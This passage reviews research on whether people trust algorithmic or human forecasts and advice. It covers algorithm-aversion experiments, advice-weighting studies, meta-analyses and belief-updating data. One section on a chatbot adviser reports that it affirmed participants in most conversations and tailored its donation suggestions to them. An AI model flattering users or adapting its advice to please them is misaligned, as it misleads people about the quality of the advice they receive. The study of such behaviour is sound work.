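Participants who had not seen the model perform greatly overestimated its accuracy. In the first admissions experiment, the control group guessed that 47 percent of the model's forecasts would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth. The bonuses show that the real figure was about 18 percent, or two or three of the 15 practice forecasts. People who had watched only the model guessed 28 percent and those who had seen both records guessed 37 percent, so both groups were, if anything, still too optimistic. In the Beta-Bernoulli model, the drops from 47 percent correspond to priors worth about 9 and 29 past outcomes. Nobody measured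 how strong participants' priors were, so the fit proves little, but neither figure is unreasonably large.

The behaviour of people who saw only the model's forecasts also makes sense. The control group estimated their own success rate at 37 percent, when it was really 14 percent. People who watched only the model saw how often it missed, which corrected their inflated view of it, but they got no feedback on their own forecasts and still overestimated themselves. They put the model's success rate at 28 percent and their own at 33 percent, so given those beliefs, they were right to bet on themselves.

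By the same logic, people who saw only their own errors should have chosen the model more often. Their average estimate of their own performance fell to 27 percent, while their estimate of the model's stayed at 48 percent. Yet they chose the model no more often than the control group did.

Choosing oneself after seeing both records is harder to defend, but it may be rational if the participant's prior about herself is stronger than her prior about the model. Suppose she expects the model to succeed 46.5 percent of the time and gives that prior the weight of 9 outcomes, because she has only just heard of the model. She expects to succeed 37 percent of the time herself and gives that prior the weight of 50 outcomes, because she has known her own judgment all her life. In the practice round, the model succeeds three times out of 15 and she succeeds twice. Her estimate for the model falls to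 29.9 percent and her estimate for herself to 31.5 percent, so she can rationally conclude that she is the better forecaster even though the model did better in practice.

The participants' stated beliefs count against this defence. People who saw both records gave the model a 37 percent chance of success and themselves 32 percent. By those averages, they expected to earn about 50 cents less over the ten forecasts by betting on themselves than by betting on the model, yet 77 percent bet on themselves. However, a minority with a very high opinion of the model could have raised its average even if most people rated their own chances slightly higher.

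Dietvorst and colleagues therefore also compared individuals. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. In the larger airline experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts. Within this group, 63 percent of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55 percent of those who had. Beliefs could still explain some of that gap, because people who had seen the model perform might still rank it first, but by a smaller margin. But anyone trying to maximize their bonus should choose the model if they rank it first by any margin, and nearly half of those who had seen it perform did not.

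In the larger airline experiment, seeing the model's record seems to have moved people's guesses about its error in the wrong direction. The control group guessed that the model would miss by 5.1 ranks on average, and its practice forecasts actually missed by 4.4. Someone who combined that prior guess with this evidence should guess between 4.4 and 5.1. People who had seen both the model's record and their own guessed 6.5, although their average guess about their own error, 8.3 ranks, was almost exactly right. Perhaps they mainly remembered the model's worst misses. In the smaller airline experiment, however, the guesses moved in the right direction, from 7.5 to 6.1, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

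### Whether people judge the same mistake more harshly

Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake. They suggest that a driver who picks a slow route will dismiss the mistake, but may stop using a navigation system that picks one. Their main evidence is the confidence ratings. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one.

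These experiments did not hold the mistake constant, since the model and the person made different errors on the same cases. Participants also started with different expectations of the two. A failure lowers an estimate in proportion to its starting value, so a learner who expected the model to succeed 47 percent of the time and herself 37 percent should lower her estimate about a quarter more after the model's miss than after her own, even if both priors are equally strong.

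People's apparent harshness towards the model also depends on what they are asked. In the larger airline experiment, the researchers asked how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank perfectly. The control group guessed 30 for the model and 17 for themselves, when the true figures were 6 and 2. People who had seen both records guessed 16 and 9. Both guesses were almost 50% lower than the control group's, so there is no sign that these people were more lenient towards themselves. People who had seen only the model's record also guessed 9 for themselves, presumably because they saw from its errors how hard the task was.

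The experiment with a stranger suggests that some of the leniency is towards oneself rather than humans in general. It was the only one of the four in which seeing the human forecaster's performance reduced confidence in that forecaster, from 3.11 to 2.79 among people who saw no model forecasts. Participants were also more likely to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, though this compares two separate experiments. But seeing the model's record still made them less likely to choose it over the stranger, so attachment to one's own forecasts cannot fully explain the effect.

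### A taste for forecasts that might be nearly perfect

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) offer a different explanation, based on what people want from a forecast. Across nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. To someone with this attitude, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 5 feels much larger than the difference between missing by 25 and missing by 30.

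A simple formula shows how this can favour a worse forecaster. Suppose a person's displeasure is the square root of the error. An algorithm that always misses by 9 causes a displeasure of 3. A human who is exactly right half the time and misses by 20 the other half has a larger average error, 10, but causes an average displeasure of only (0 + 4.47)/2, or 2.24, so the person prefers the human. If the task were predictable enough for the algorithm to miss by only 1 each time, it would cause a displeasure of 1 and the person would prefer the algorithm. Dietvorst and Bharti therefore expect people to reject good algorithms mainly where outcomes are inherently uncertain.

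On this account, a person may correctly learn from the model's errors that the task is too uncertain for the model to come close very often, and still abandon it because she prefers to gamble on a human. Whether that is a mistake depends on how errors of different sizes affect her. She is right to gamble if a near miss is as useless to her as a large error.

The payment rules in the original experiments gave participants some reason to focus on near-perfect forecasts. In the airline task, an error of seven ranks earned nothing, so larger errors didn't reduce pay any further. But the model earned more than people did even under that rule. The explanation also requires people to think that the human is more likely to be nearly perfect, and participants in the larger airline experiment thought the opposite. Those who had seen both records rated the chance of a perfect forecast at 4.9 out of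 9 for the model and 3.9 for themselves. A preference for near-perfect forecasts may well explain many rejections of algorithms, but it doesn't explain the rejections in these experiments.

The experiment that varied the payment rule points instead to self-confidence. Participants who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than 5 percentiles, chose the model less often than those whose pay depended on their average error. The easy target left their confidence in the model about the same but raised their confidence in themselves from 2.67 to 3.20. A rational user who became more confident in their own forecasts would also need more confidence in the model before delegating to it.

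People may also judge the model by the wrong standard. Dietvorst's business school, Chicago Booth, describes a study in which participants believed that an algorithm would outperform them but stuck with human forecasts after hearing that it usually fell short of their performance goal. Dietvorst thinks people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better. This would explain why participants who rated the model above themselves still bet on themselves.

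### The belief that people learn and models do not

People who expect to improve have a reason to choose their own forecasts over a model's, even after a poor start. In four of the experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the human and the model on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Participants favoured the human for learning from mistakes (averages between 3.7 and 3.9) and getting better with practice (3.6 to 3.9), but favoured the model for weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes.

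Participants were right that the model would not learn during the experiment, but they overestimated how much they would learn themselves. In the first admissions experiment, people who practised alongside the model missed by 26.7 percentiles on average, and the average error in the bonus round, across all participants, was 26.6. The bonus round gave no feedback, and in the airline task it was a single forecast. The ratings are also weak evidence about why people chose as they did, because people gave them after choosing and may have been justifying their choice. Experiments that show users an improving system can test beliefs about learning more directly.

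### Letting people adjust the forecast

All these experiments made participants hand over the decision completely or not at all. *Not So Averse After All*, a study of managerial forecasting, replaces this usual choice because it requires people to abandon their own forecast. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) kept the choice but let some participants adjust the model's forecasts if they chose the model.

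Participants forecast high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. The researchers told everyone that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, but didn't show them its errors beforehand. Among 288 participants in a laboratory, 32 percent chose the model if they had to accept its 20 forecasts unchanged. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and 73 percent chose it when they could overrule any 10 of the 20.

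The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In an online experiment with 816 participants, 47 percent chose a model whose forecasts they could not change. The figure rose to 71 percent when they could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent with up to 5, and 68 percent with up to 2. Errors averaged 17.5 percentiles, so people cannot have expected a change of 2 to improve accuracy much. The researchers could not detect any difference between the three limits. This counts against the idea that many participants were almost indifferent and needed only a slight push, because a larger limit allows more correction and should then have persuaded more of them.

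A third experiment, with 818 participants, tested whether this willingness persists after feedback. People made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned their average error, and chose a method for ten more. In every group, over 80 percent chose to use the model in some way. Thirty percent of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round now chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. However, the groups had received different information, because people who had used the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own and so did not learn how badly they would have done.

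In that second round, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by an average of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 20.3 for those who chose unlimited adjustments and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. The model alone missed by 18.2, so the limited adjustments did no measurable harm. Participants chose their own method, but the researchers found the same advantage when they compared everyone offered limited adjustments with everyone offered unlimited ones. They caution that larger adjustments may help when forecasters know something that the model does not.

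People are more willing to use forecasts they can adjust, whether the forecasts come from an algorithm or a person. In a supplementary study with about 2,000 people, some participants could use the model's forecasts and others could use another person's, and all were told that the forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 46 to 69 percent and the share who chose the other person from 21 to 41 percent. Many more people accepted the model than the person in both cases, despite the same stated error, which looks more like the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found than like harsher treatment of machines. Hearing a forecaster's average error may affect people less than watching the errors happen.

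### Replications and repeated advice

The original result has held up in close replications. The larger airline experiment was a replication of the smaller one. Jung and Seiter (2021) then repeated it independently and found a drop of similar size, according to *Replication report resources*, a guide for students planning a replication. That drop is around 14 percentage points, so the 40-point fall in the first admissions experiment is a poor guide to the size of the drop in other tasks.

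Results are more mixed when people receive numerical advice and can move part of the way towards it. Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, did not replicate the finding that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. However, Dietvorst and colleagues' claim is about what happens after errors, not about a general preference. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* followed 401 people who made financial predictions outside the laboratory over 18 days. They tended to use an algorithm's advice less when the advice was inaccurate.

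*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) came closer to a test that the original experiments lacked, in which a human and an algorithm make exactly the same mistake. Participants managed a city's flood defences and forecast a river's level ten times, losing money for every centimetre of error. After each first estimate, they saw advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert, with identical numbers under both labels. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30 percent of their starting money, but all the later advice was good.

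After the bad advice, the weight participants gave to advice changed by almost the same amount whether it was labeled as coming from an algorithm or an expert, with a difference of 0.007. But with 87 participants, this estimate is very imprecise, and the data are compatible with a difference of roughly 0.27 in either direction. The experiment therefore did not find algorithm aversion, but it did not rule it out either. Over the next eight rounds, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.28 more than the weight on the expert's, though this estimate is also uncertain.

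Two features of this experiment would make even a rational user more forgiving of a bad forecast than the original experiments would. The screen displayed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so participants could weigh one bad forecast against a substantial record. They also kept seeing the advice whether or not they had followed it, which gave them nine chances to see the adviser forecast well again. In the original experiments, people made one choice after the practice round and could not change it later.

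## Advice-taking experiments and meta-analyses: when people prefer algorithmic advice

Before they have seen an adviser perform, people tend to give numerical advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than from ordinary people. Logg and colleagues found this "algorithm appreciation" in several tasks by giving everyone the same advice and changing only the label. Their result is consistent with the finding that people abandon a forecasting model after seeing it err, because most people who had not yet seen that model perform also chose it. Across hundreds of comparisons covering a wider range of tasks, people on average slightly prefer humans to AI, but the preference varies greatly with the task and with who the human is.

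### One number under two labels

Logg and colleagues averaged many people's estimates to produce good advice that they could truthfully describe as either human or algorithmic. An average is both the opinion of a group and the output of a very simple algorithm. In the weight-guessing task, the advice was 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 people in an earlier experiment. Some participants read that it was the average estimate of past participants, while others read that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates.

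The researchers then moved to more subjective tasks. In one, participants forecast the next Billboard Hot 100 positions of ten songs after seeing how the songs had ranked in previous weeks. In another, they read a description of a woman named Julia or a man named Mike, looked at a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find this person and how much the two would enjoy dinner together. The table gives the average weight on advice in these experiments and in two later ones.

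| Task | Participants | Description of the human adviser | Weight on human advice | Weight on algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Weight, repeated | 102 | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
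| Another visual estimate | 671 | One person out of 314 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Participants gave the algorithm between 0.10 and 0.16 more weight in every comparison. The first row is the cleanest comparison, because both groups read that the number came from past participants' estimates. In the song and attraction tasks, participants weren't told where the algorithm's estimate came from, so they could reasonably think it had better data. In the last two rows, the human adviser was a single person, and a rational participant might well expect an algorithm to do better than one person.

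On average, participants never gave the algorithm more weight than their own first guess. If they were weighting the advice optimally given their beliefs, a weight of 0.30 would mean they thought the adviser's error variance was 2.3 times their own, and a weight of 0.45 would mean 1.2 times. The advice was off by one pound. The label also affected participants' confidence. Their stated chance of being within 10 pounds of the truth rose from 71 to 80 percent when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, but only to 75 percent when the same advice was labelled as coming from people.

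Researchers in the field expected people to prefer human advice. Logg and colleagues recruited 119 of them, mainly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and asked them to predict the results of the attraction experiment from its materials. More accurate predictions improved their chances of winning $100. On average, they predicted that participants would give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given it about 0.12 less. Graduate students and senior researchers were equally wrong. Logg and colleagues note that other papers often cite the 2015 aversion experiments as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, which those experiments did not show.

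### When the rival is one's own judgment

People are less likely to choose an algorithm's estimate over their own than over another person's. Logg and colleagues showed this with the airline task from the aversion experiments, in which participants rank a US state by its number of departing passengers. None of the 403 participants saw any past forecasts. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 percent bet their bonus on the algorithm, compared with 66 percent when the alternative was their own estimate.

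The difference seems to come from participants' confidence in their own estimates. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5), but one group was more confident in their own estimates (2.86) than the other group was in a fellow participant's (2.53).

Professional forecasters were even more reluctant. Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 people recruited online the photograph task and three forecasting questions. The online participants gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the roughly 0.30 typical in advice-taking experiments. Their expertise might justify discounting a less skilled forecaster's advice on a geopolitical question, but it does not prepare them to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph.

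Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm cost the professionals accuracy. With human advice, the two groups forecast about equally well. With the algorithm's advice, the online participants did better. But this result rests on three events, and the advice was poor on one of them:

| Question | Advice | Outcome | Error score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
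| Will a North American or EU government impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on December 29 | 1.55 |
| Will the United Kingdom invoke Article 50 before July 2017? | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The error score is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared distance between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). The advice averaged 0.68. Someone who answered "50 percent" to all three questions would have averaged 0.50, and moving any fixed fraction of the way towards the advice would have worsened her average. The advice could improve only the forecasts of people who started further from the truth, such as those confident that Tesla would succeed. If the sanctions had come three days later, ignoring the advice would have looked much more harmful to accuracy. The low weight that the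 professionals gave to advice is better evidence of a bad habit than their error scores are.

### Preferring the algorithm and still underusing it

People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. In the experiment with 671 participants, one group received advice from a person drawn at random from a pool of 314, and the other from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. Logg and colleagues compared the weight participants gave the advice with the weight that would have made their estimates most accurate, which was 0.5 for one random person and 1 for the average of 314. Participants gave the single person 0.24, which is 0.26 too little, and the algorithm 0.34, which is 0.66 too little.

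The benchmark of 1 is a slight rounding. A participant who is no better or worse than the people in the pool is in effect one more member of the crowd. The most accurate estimate counts all 315 guesses equally, so the advice deserves a weight of 314/315. This holds even if everyone tends to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of N people has error variance s² and that any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The average of the N guesses has an error variance of s²(r + (1 − r)/N), and its covariance with the participant's own error is rs². Putting these into the formula for correlated errors gives

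best weight = (1 − r) / [(1 − r)(1 + 1/N)] = N/(N + 1),

so r cancels out.

Overconfidence could easily explain the low weight on the single adviser. If errors are independent, a weight of 0.24 is right for someone whose error variance is about a third of the adviser's, and many people may believe that about themselves. But a weight of 0.34 on the average of 314 people is right only for someone whose error variance is about one six-hundredth of a typical group member's, and hardly anyone can have believed that. More likely, participants did not realise how much averaging reduces error. They also read only that the algorithm was "based on" 314 people's estimates, so they had to guess how it used them, and someone who suspected a bad method could reasonably give it less weight.

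### How appreciation and aversion fit together

The most important difference between the two lines of research is whether participants had seen the algorithm perform. Logg and colleagues never showed participants its performance, so they measured people's starting expectations. The aversion experiments measured people's choices after they had seen the algorithm make errors. The 66 percent that Logg and colleagues found in the airline task is therefore comparable to the 54 percent who chose the model in the control group of the larger airline experiment, not to the lower figures for people who had seen the model's record. Even so, the two studies had different participants and payment rules.

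High starting expectations also make disappointment more likely, because a failure lowers a high estimate more than a low one. But if a rational user starts out expecting more of the algorithm than of the human adviser, and is equally confident in both estimates, she will still expect more of the algorithm after each has failed once. Her appreciation will turn into aversion only if the algorithm's record is much worse than she expected, as the model's was in the admissions task.

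The measure researchers use can also change whether people appear to prefer algorithmic advice. Someone who gives 0.45 weight to an algorithm's advice and 0.30 to a person's shows algorithm appreciation. But if she had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and her own, she might well keep her own, and the researcher would record that she rejected the algorithm.

Neither the measure nor the rival fully explains when people prefer algorithmic advice. In the aversion experiments, seeing the model's record made people less likely to bet on it even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. Errors also don't always turn people against a machine. Logg and colleagues cite Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), whose participants agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when they thought it came from an "expert system" than when they thought it came from a human. Dijkstra (1999)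 found that this preference persisted even after people saw the system err. Leffrang and colleagues measured weight on advice after one bad flood forecast and found no extra penalty for the algorithm, but they had too few participants to rule one out.

### What the meta-analyses pooled

Two meta-analyses from 2025 combine hundreds of comparisons between people's responses to AI and to humans. Both express each comparison as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average responses divided by the standard deviation of individual responses. Positive values here mean people favoured the AI. The weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues had a d of 0.42.

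In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) analysed 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they think both that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not call for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people favoured AI (d = 0.27). Otherwise they favoured humans (d = −0.50).

MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) counts 93 "decision contexts" across the studies, such as using AI to diagnose cancer. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, coders rated how capable people think AI is in each context and how much personalization the context requires. Forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting fell into the group favourable to AI, but recommending films did not because the coders thought it required personalization.

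In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues report a version of the analysis that divides the contexts at the median of each rating:

| Perceived AI capability | Need for personalization | Samples | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 52 | 0.20 |
| High | High | 23 | −0.36 |
| Low | High | 38 | −0.40 |
| Low | Low | 37 | −0.70 |

Where the coders rated AI as capable, people mildly preferred it unless the task called for personalization, in which case they preferred humans. Where the coders rated AI as less capable, people preferred humans either way. Results within each group varied widely. Qin and colleagues estimate that four in five new studies of capable AI on tasks that don't call for personalization would have true effects between −0.26 and 0.66, so some would still find aversion to AI. The two ratings help predict the average preference across studies,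 but they don't reliably predict how people will respond to a particular product.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21, a mild preference for humans. They coded the experiments for what the researchers called the AI, the field of application, the kind of human the AI was compared with, and whether participants reported a judgment, reported a feeling or did something.

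The two teams mostly differ in how they summarise similar evidence. One found appreciation under some conditions, and the other found aversion on average. Weighting the four averages in the table by their numbers of samples gives an overall average of about −0.26, close to what Zehnle and colleagues found. Without the eight outliers, the weighted average is −0.20.

An overall average like this depends heavily on what researchers chose to study. With effects of 0.27 in favourable contexts and −0.50 in all others, the average would be zero if 65 percent of the studies concerned favourable contexts. Even if people's attitudes stayed the same, more studies of therapy and job interviews would make them look more averse to AI, and more studies of fraud detection would make them look less averse.

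Results also depend on whom the algorithm is compared with. The human was an expert in about four-fifths of the effect sizes that Zehnle and colleagues collected, and those effects averaged −0.27. When the human was not an expert, the average was 0.01. Logg and colleagues compared algorithms with ordinary participants, and they suggest that people might prefer a human expert to either. An experiment that compares a doctor with an AI therefore also measures how people respond to professional credentials.

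The two meta-analyses contradict each other about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots, though this result comes from only 13 effect sizes. Comparisons between kinds of studies are weaker evidence than experiments, because studies of robots and studies of algorithms also differ in their tasks, questions and participants.

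### Whether people are becoming less averse

Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to AI have become less negative. The average was −0.42 for work published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for work from 2020 onwards. It had reached zero for judgments of competence and performance but was still −0.19 for behaviour. Qin and colleagues' theory would predict such a trend in tasks that need no personal treatment, because people should increasingly prefer AI for those tasks as they come to think it more capable.

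Some of the change may come from how studies are done rather than from the public. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic studies, so a shift towards realistic methods would by itself move the average towards zero, as would a shift in the tasks that researchers study. Most of the participants also answered before they could have used a modern chatbot, because the newest articles that Qin and colleagues included are from 2022, and the newest in Zehnle and colleagues are from 2023.

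### Why a preference says little about learning

Almost all of these effect sizes come from comparing people's responses to AI and to humans at a single point in time. At best, such a comparison measures the average of a person's prior but not its strength, so it gives no standard for how much the next success or failure should change anyone's belief.

The pooled data are especially unsuited to studying the effect of errors. The coders for Qin and colleagues rated contexts, so forecasting students' grades has the same rating whether or not participants have just watched the model fail. The data include both the 2015 aversion experiments and the 2019 appreciation experiments, but the main difference between them is whether people had seen the algorithm perform, which is not one of the theory's two conditions.

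The reason for a preference may affect how easily experience can change it. A run of right answers should win over people who avoid an AI because they think it is inaccurate, but it may not help much with people who want someone to consider their individual case. In MIT Sloan's example of software that screens job applications, a recruiter may see a routine task that AI does well, while an applicant sees a decision about her as a person. The recruiter will also find out how some of the chosen candidates perform, but a rejected applicant never learns whether the software was right about her.

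### Language models as advisers

Logg and colleagues could put two labels on the same number, 163, but a language model gives advice in sentences, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the advice. A chatbot's text usually differs from a person's in length, tone and detail, so people may prefer it whoever they think wrote it. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two effects, using financial advice written in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online community, with the same facts and recommendation in each. Participants saw the correct source, a false one or none. People who rate AI-style advice highly even under a planner's name like the style, while those who do so only under the AI's name are responding to the label.

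Recent experiments have found little sign of a general aversion to AI when people know the source. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had participants evaluate answers to factual and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

In an experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants agreed with algorithmic advice as often as with human advice but took longer to accept it. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. The threshold was higher for algorithmic advice, which means that participants wanted more evidence before accepting or rejecting it. Agreement rates alone would have shown no aversion to algorithmic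 advice. The extra time could also be useful for oversight if people use it to check the advice.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between trust and behaviour. Participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some had no advice. All knew which kind of adviser they were supposed to have. The data cover 572 people, including the human advisers.

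Participants rated the chatbot far above the human advisers for trustworthiness (d = 0.92), rationality (0.98) and quality of advice (0.89). These effects are several times the average in the meta-analyses. But the amounts participants gave away did not differ significantly between groups, averaging £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

People may have given more weight to the adviser they trusted and still donated similar amounts, because the chatbot and the human advisers gave similar suggestions. When advisers named an amount, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. If someone first planned to give £20 and was then advised to give £36, giving the chatbot 0.15 more weight than a person, as in the weight-guessing task, would raise the donation by only £2.40. The group averages are uncertain by about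 £4 in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. Maier and colleagues also ran a more sensitive test, comparing the two advice groups after adjusting for what people had first planned to give, and again found no clear difference.

The high ratings are not good evidence that the chatbot was a better adviser either. It wrote 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for a human, and gave reasons and facts more often. It also affirmed what the participant was doing in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how much to give, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so its much lower suggestions in conversation must have been a response to the people it was talking to. People who judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them will find one that adapts to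 them reliable, whatever their views are.

Other experiments look at whether people seek AI advice at all. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants played a city manager making forecasts about municipal tasks. The numerical advice was labeled as coming from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. When participants saw numbers from both AIs, they kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first estimate and divided the rest between the two. But when they had to take an extra step to get the personal AI's advice, some did not try, and others tried without success. Most advice-taking experiments show everyone the advice automatically, so they can miss people who would give it a high weight but rarely ask for it.

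In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), people became more confident in an AI without being shown that it had been right. Participants planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, and could copy as much as they liked from a plan written by GPT-4. In the first study, with 200 people, those who asked for the plan tended to have more confidence in the AI and less in themselves, as one would expect if they were choosing the better of two options. In the second study, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would see the advice. Seeing it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves.

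Someone who knows about camping can recognize a sensible plan and reasonably become more confident in its source. But Colombatto and colleagues had removed an important step from every plan. Participants who chose to see the AI's plan or relied on it wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss that step. They could judge the steps they saw, but the experiment did not tell them what was missing, so their confidence could rise without any correction for the omission.

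## Experiments that record beliefs after every success and failure

When people estimate an AI's accuracy after each of its answers, most leave their estimate unchanged after any one answer, and the others change it by about 12 points on average. The changes are usually in the right direction, but averaged over everyone, they are only about half as large as Bayes' rule requires. The larger individual changes may help explain why many people in the forecasting experiments abandoned a model after watching it make ordinary errors.

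### Half the Bayesian step

The fullest record comes from the delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues, in which 240 people estimated the AI's accuracy after every trial. Each person completed ten trials of each of three tasks, with the tasks in random order, for a total of 7,200 trials. They had to discover for themselves that the AI was right on 30 percent of the grammar questions, 60 percent of the travel plans and 90 percent of the questions about pictures.

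To calculate how far each estimate should have moved, the researchers used the prior strengths that they had inferred from what participants said they would believe after one right answer or one wrong one. After outcome number t, a participant's estimate should change by

(outcome − previous Bayesian estimate) / (n + t),

where n is her prior strength and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If her prior is worth four outcomes, her first change should cover a fifth of the distance to the outcome, her second a sixth, and so on.

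Biswas and colleagues then regressed the changes people reported on the changes that Bayes' rule required. A slope of 1 would mean that people updated as the rule required on average, and a slope of 0 would mean that they ignored the evidence. The slope was 0.52 when the researchers kept only the most coherent answers to the hypothetical questions, which left 3,430 changes. It was between 0.47 and 0.49 under looser rules that kept up to 6,560 changes. So people who should have lowered their estimate by 10 points lowered it by about 5 on average. Psychologists call this conservatism, and Ward Edwards described it in the 1960s.

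The benchmark is less reliable than the narrow range of slopes suggests. On the first trial, the "Bayesian" change is roughly the change that the participant said she would make. If she then changes her belief by only half as much, she may be learning too slowly, or she may have overestimated how much she would react. People rarely have to predict how one mistake will affect their opinion of a machine, and some are probably bad at it.

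Random error in the inferred strengths would also lower the slope. Suppose everyone has a prior worth ten outcomes and follows Bayes' rule exactly, but the hypothetical answers imply a strength of 5 for half of them and 20 for the other half. After the first outcome, the regression would give a slope of 0.65, even though nobody is conservative. Understating the strength of someone's prior overstates the change that Bayes' rule requires, and these large values have the most influence on the regression. Over ten equally surprising outcomes, the slope would be about 0.76, because the prior matters less as evidence accumulates. Errors of that size would account for about half of the shortfall that Biswas and colleagues found.

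Nobody knows how large the noise was. The looser rules don't settle the question, because the hypothetical answers still supply at least two-thirds of the strengths under every rule. Errors in the opening estimate would raise the slope instead. Someone who carelessly reports 90 when she means 80 will probably lower her next report, and after a failure this makes her look more responsive than she is. The finding that people update too little on average is plausible and agrees with much earlier research, but 0.52 shouldn't be read as a measured constant.

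### What carried over from one task to the next

The carry-over of 3 to 4 points in every 10 could be rational for users who think the tasks are related. More fundamentally, it is unclear how much of the carry-over, if any, came from experience with the AI.

Participants who were generally more willing to trust automation gave higher opening estimates, by 8.4 points for each extra point on a five-point scale of that willingness. Such a person will tend to give a high estimate at the end of one task and again at the start of the next, even if she has learned nothing in between. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with herself, the carry-over between tasks fell to 0.4 points per 10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

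That figure is probably too low. Each person changed task only twice, and someone who happens to start her second task with an unusually high estimate will probably end it with a high estimate too. Her opening estimate for the third task will then look low compared with her opening estimate for the second, which hides some of the carry-over.

The random task order gives cleaner evidence. For every 10 points by which the AI had been more accurate on the previous task, participants' first estimate of its accuracy on the next task was about 0.9 points higher. Someone who came to travel planning from the picture questions, where the AI was right 90 percent of the time, started about 5 points higher than someone who came from grammar, where it was right 30 percent of the time. This effect is much smaller than the headline figure suggests, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, since participants'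 final estimates presumably differed by less than the AI's true accuracy did.

### What predicted delegation

Participants delegated more often when they thought the AI was more accurate and less often when they were more confident in themselves. In a statistical model that includes both factors, rating the AI's accuracy 10 points higher raises the odds of delegating by about 21 percent, and 10 more points of self-confidence lower them by about 14 percent. If the probability of delegating were 50 percent, the first change would raise it to 55 percent and the second would lower it to 46 percent.

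A user who simply picks whoever seems more likely to be right, themselves or the AI, should respond only to the difference between their two estimates. Beliefs about the AI and beliefs about themselves should then have equal and opposite effects on reliance, and both measured effects are uncertain enough that this could be true. Biswas and colleagues describe beliefs about the AI as the stronger influence, but their data do not clearly show that.

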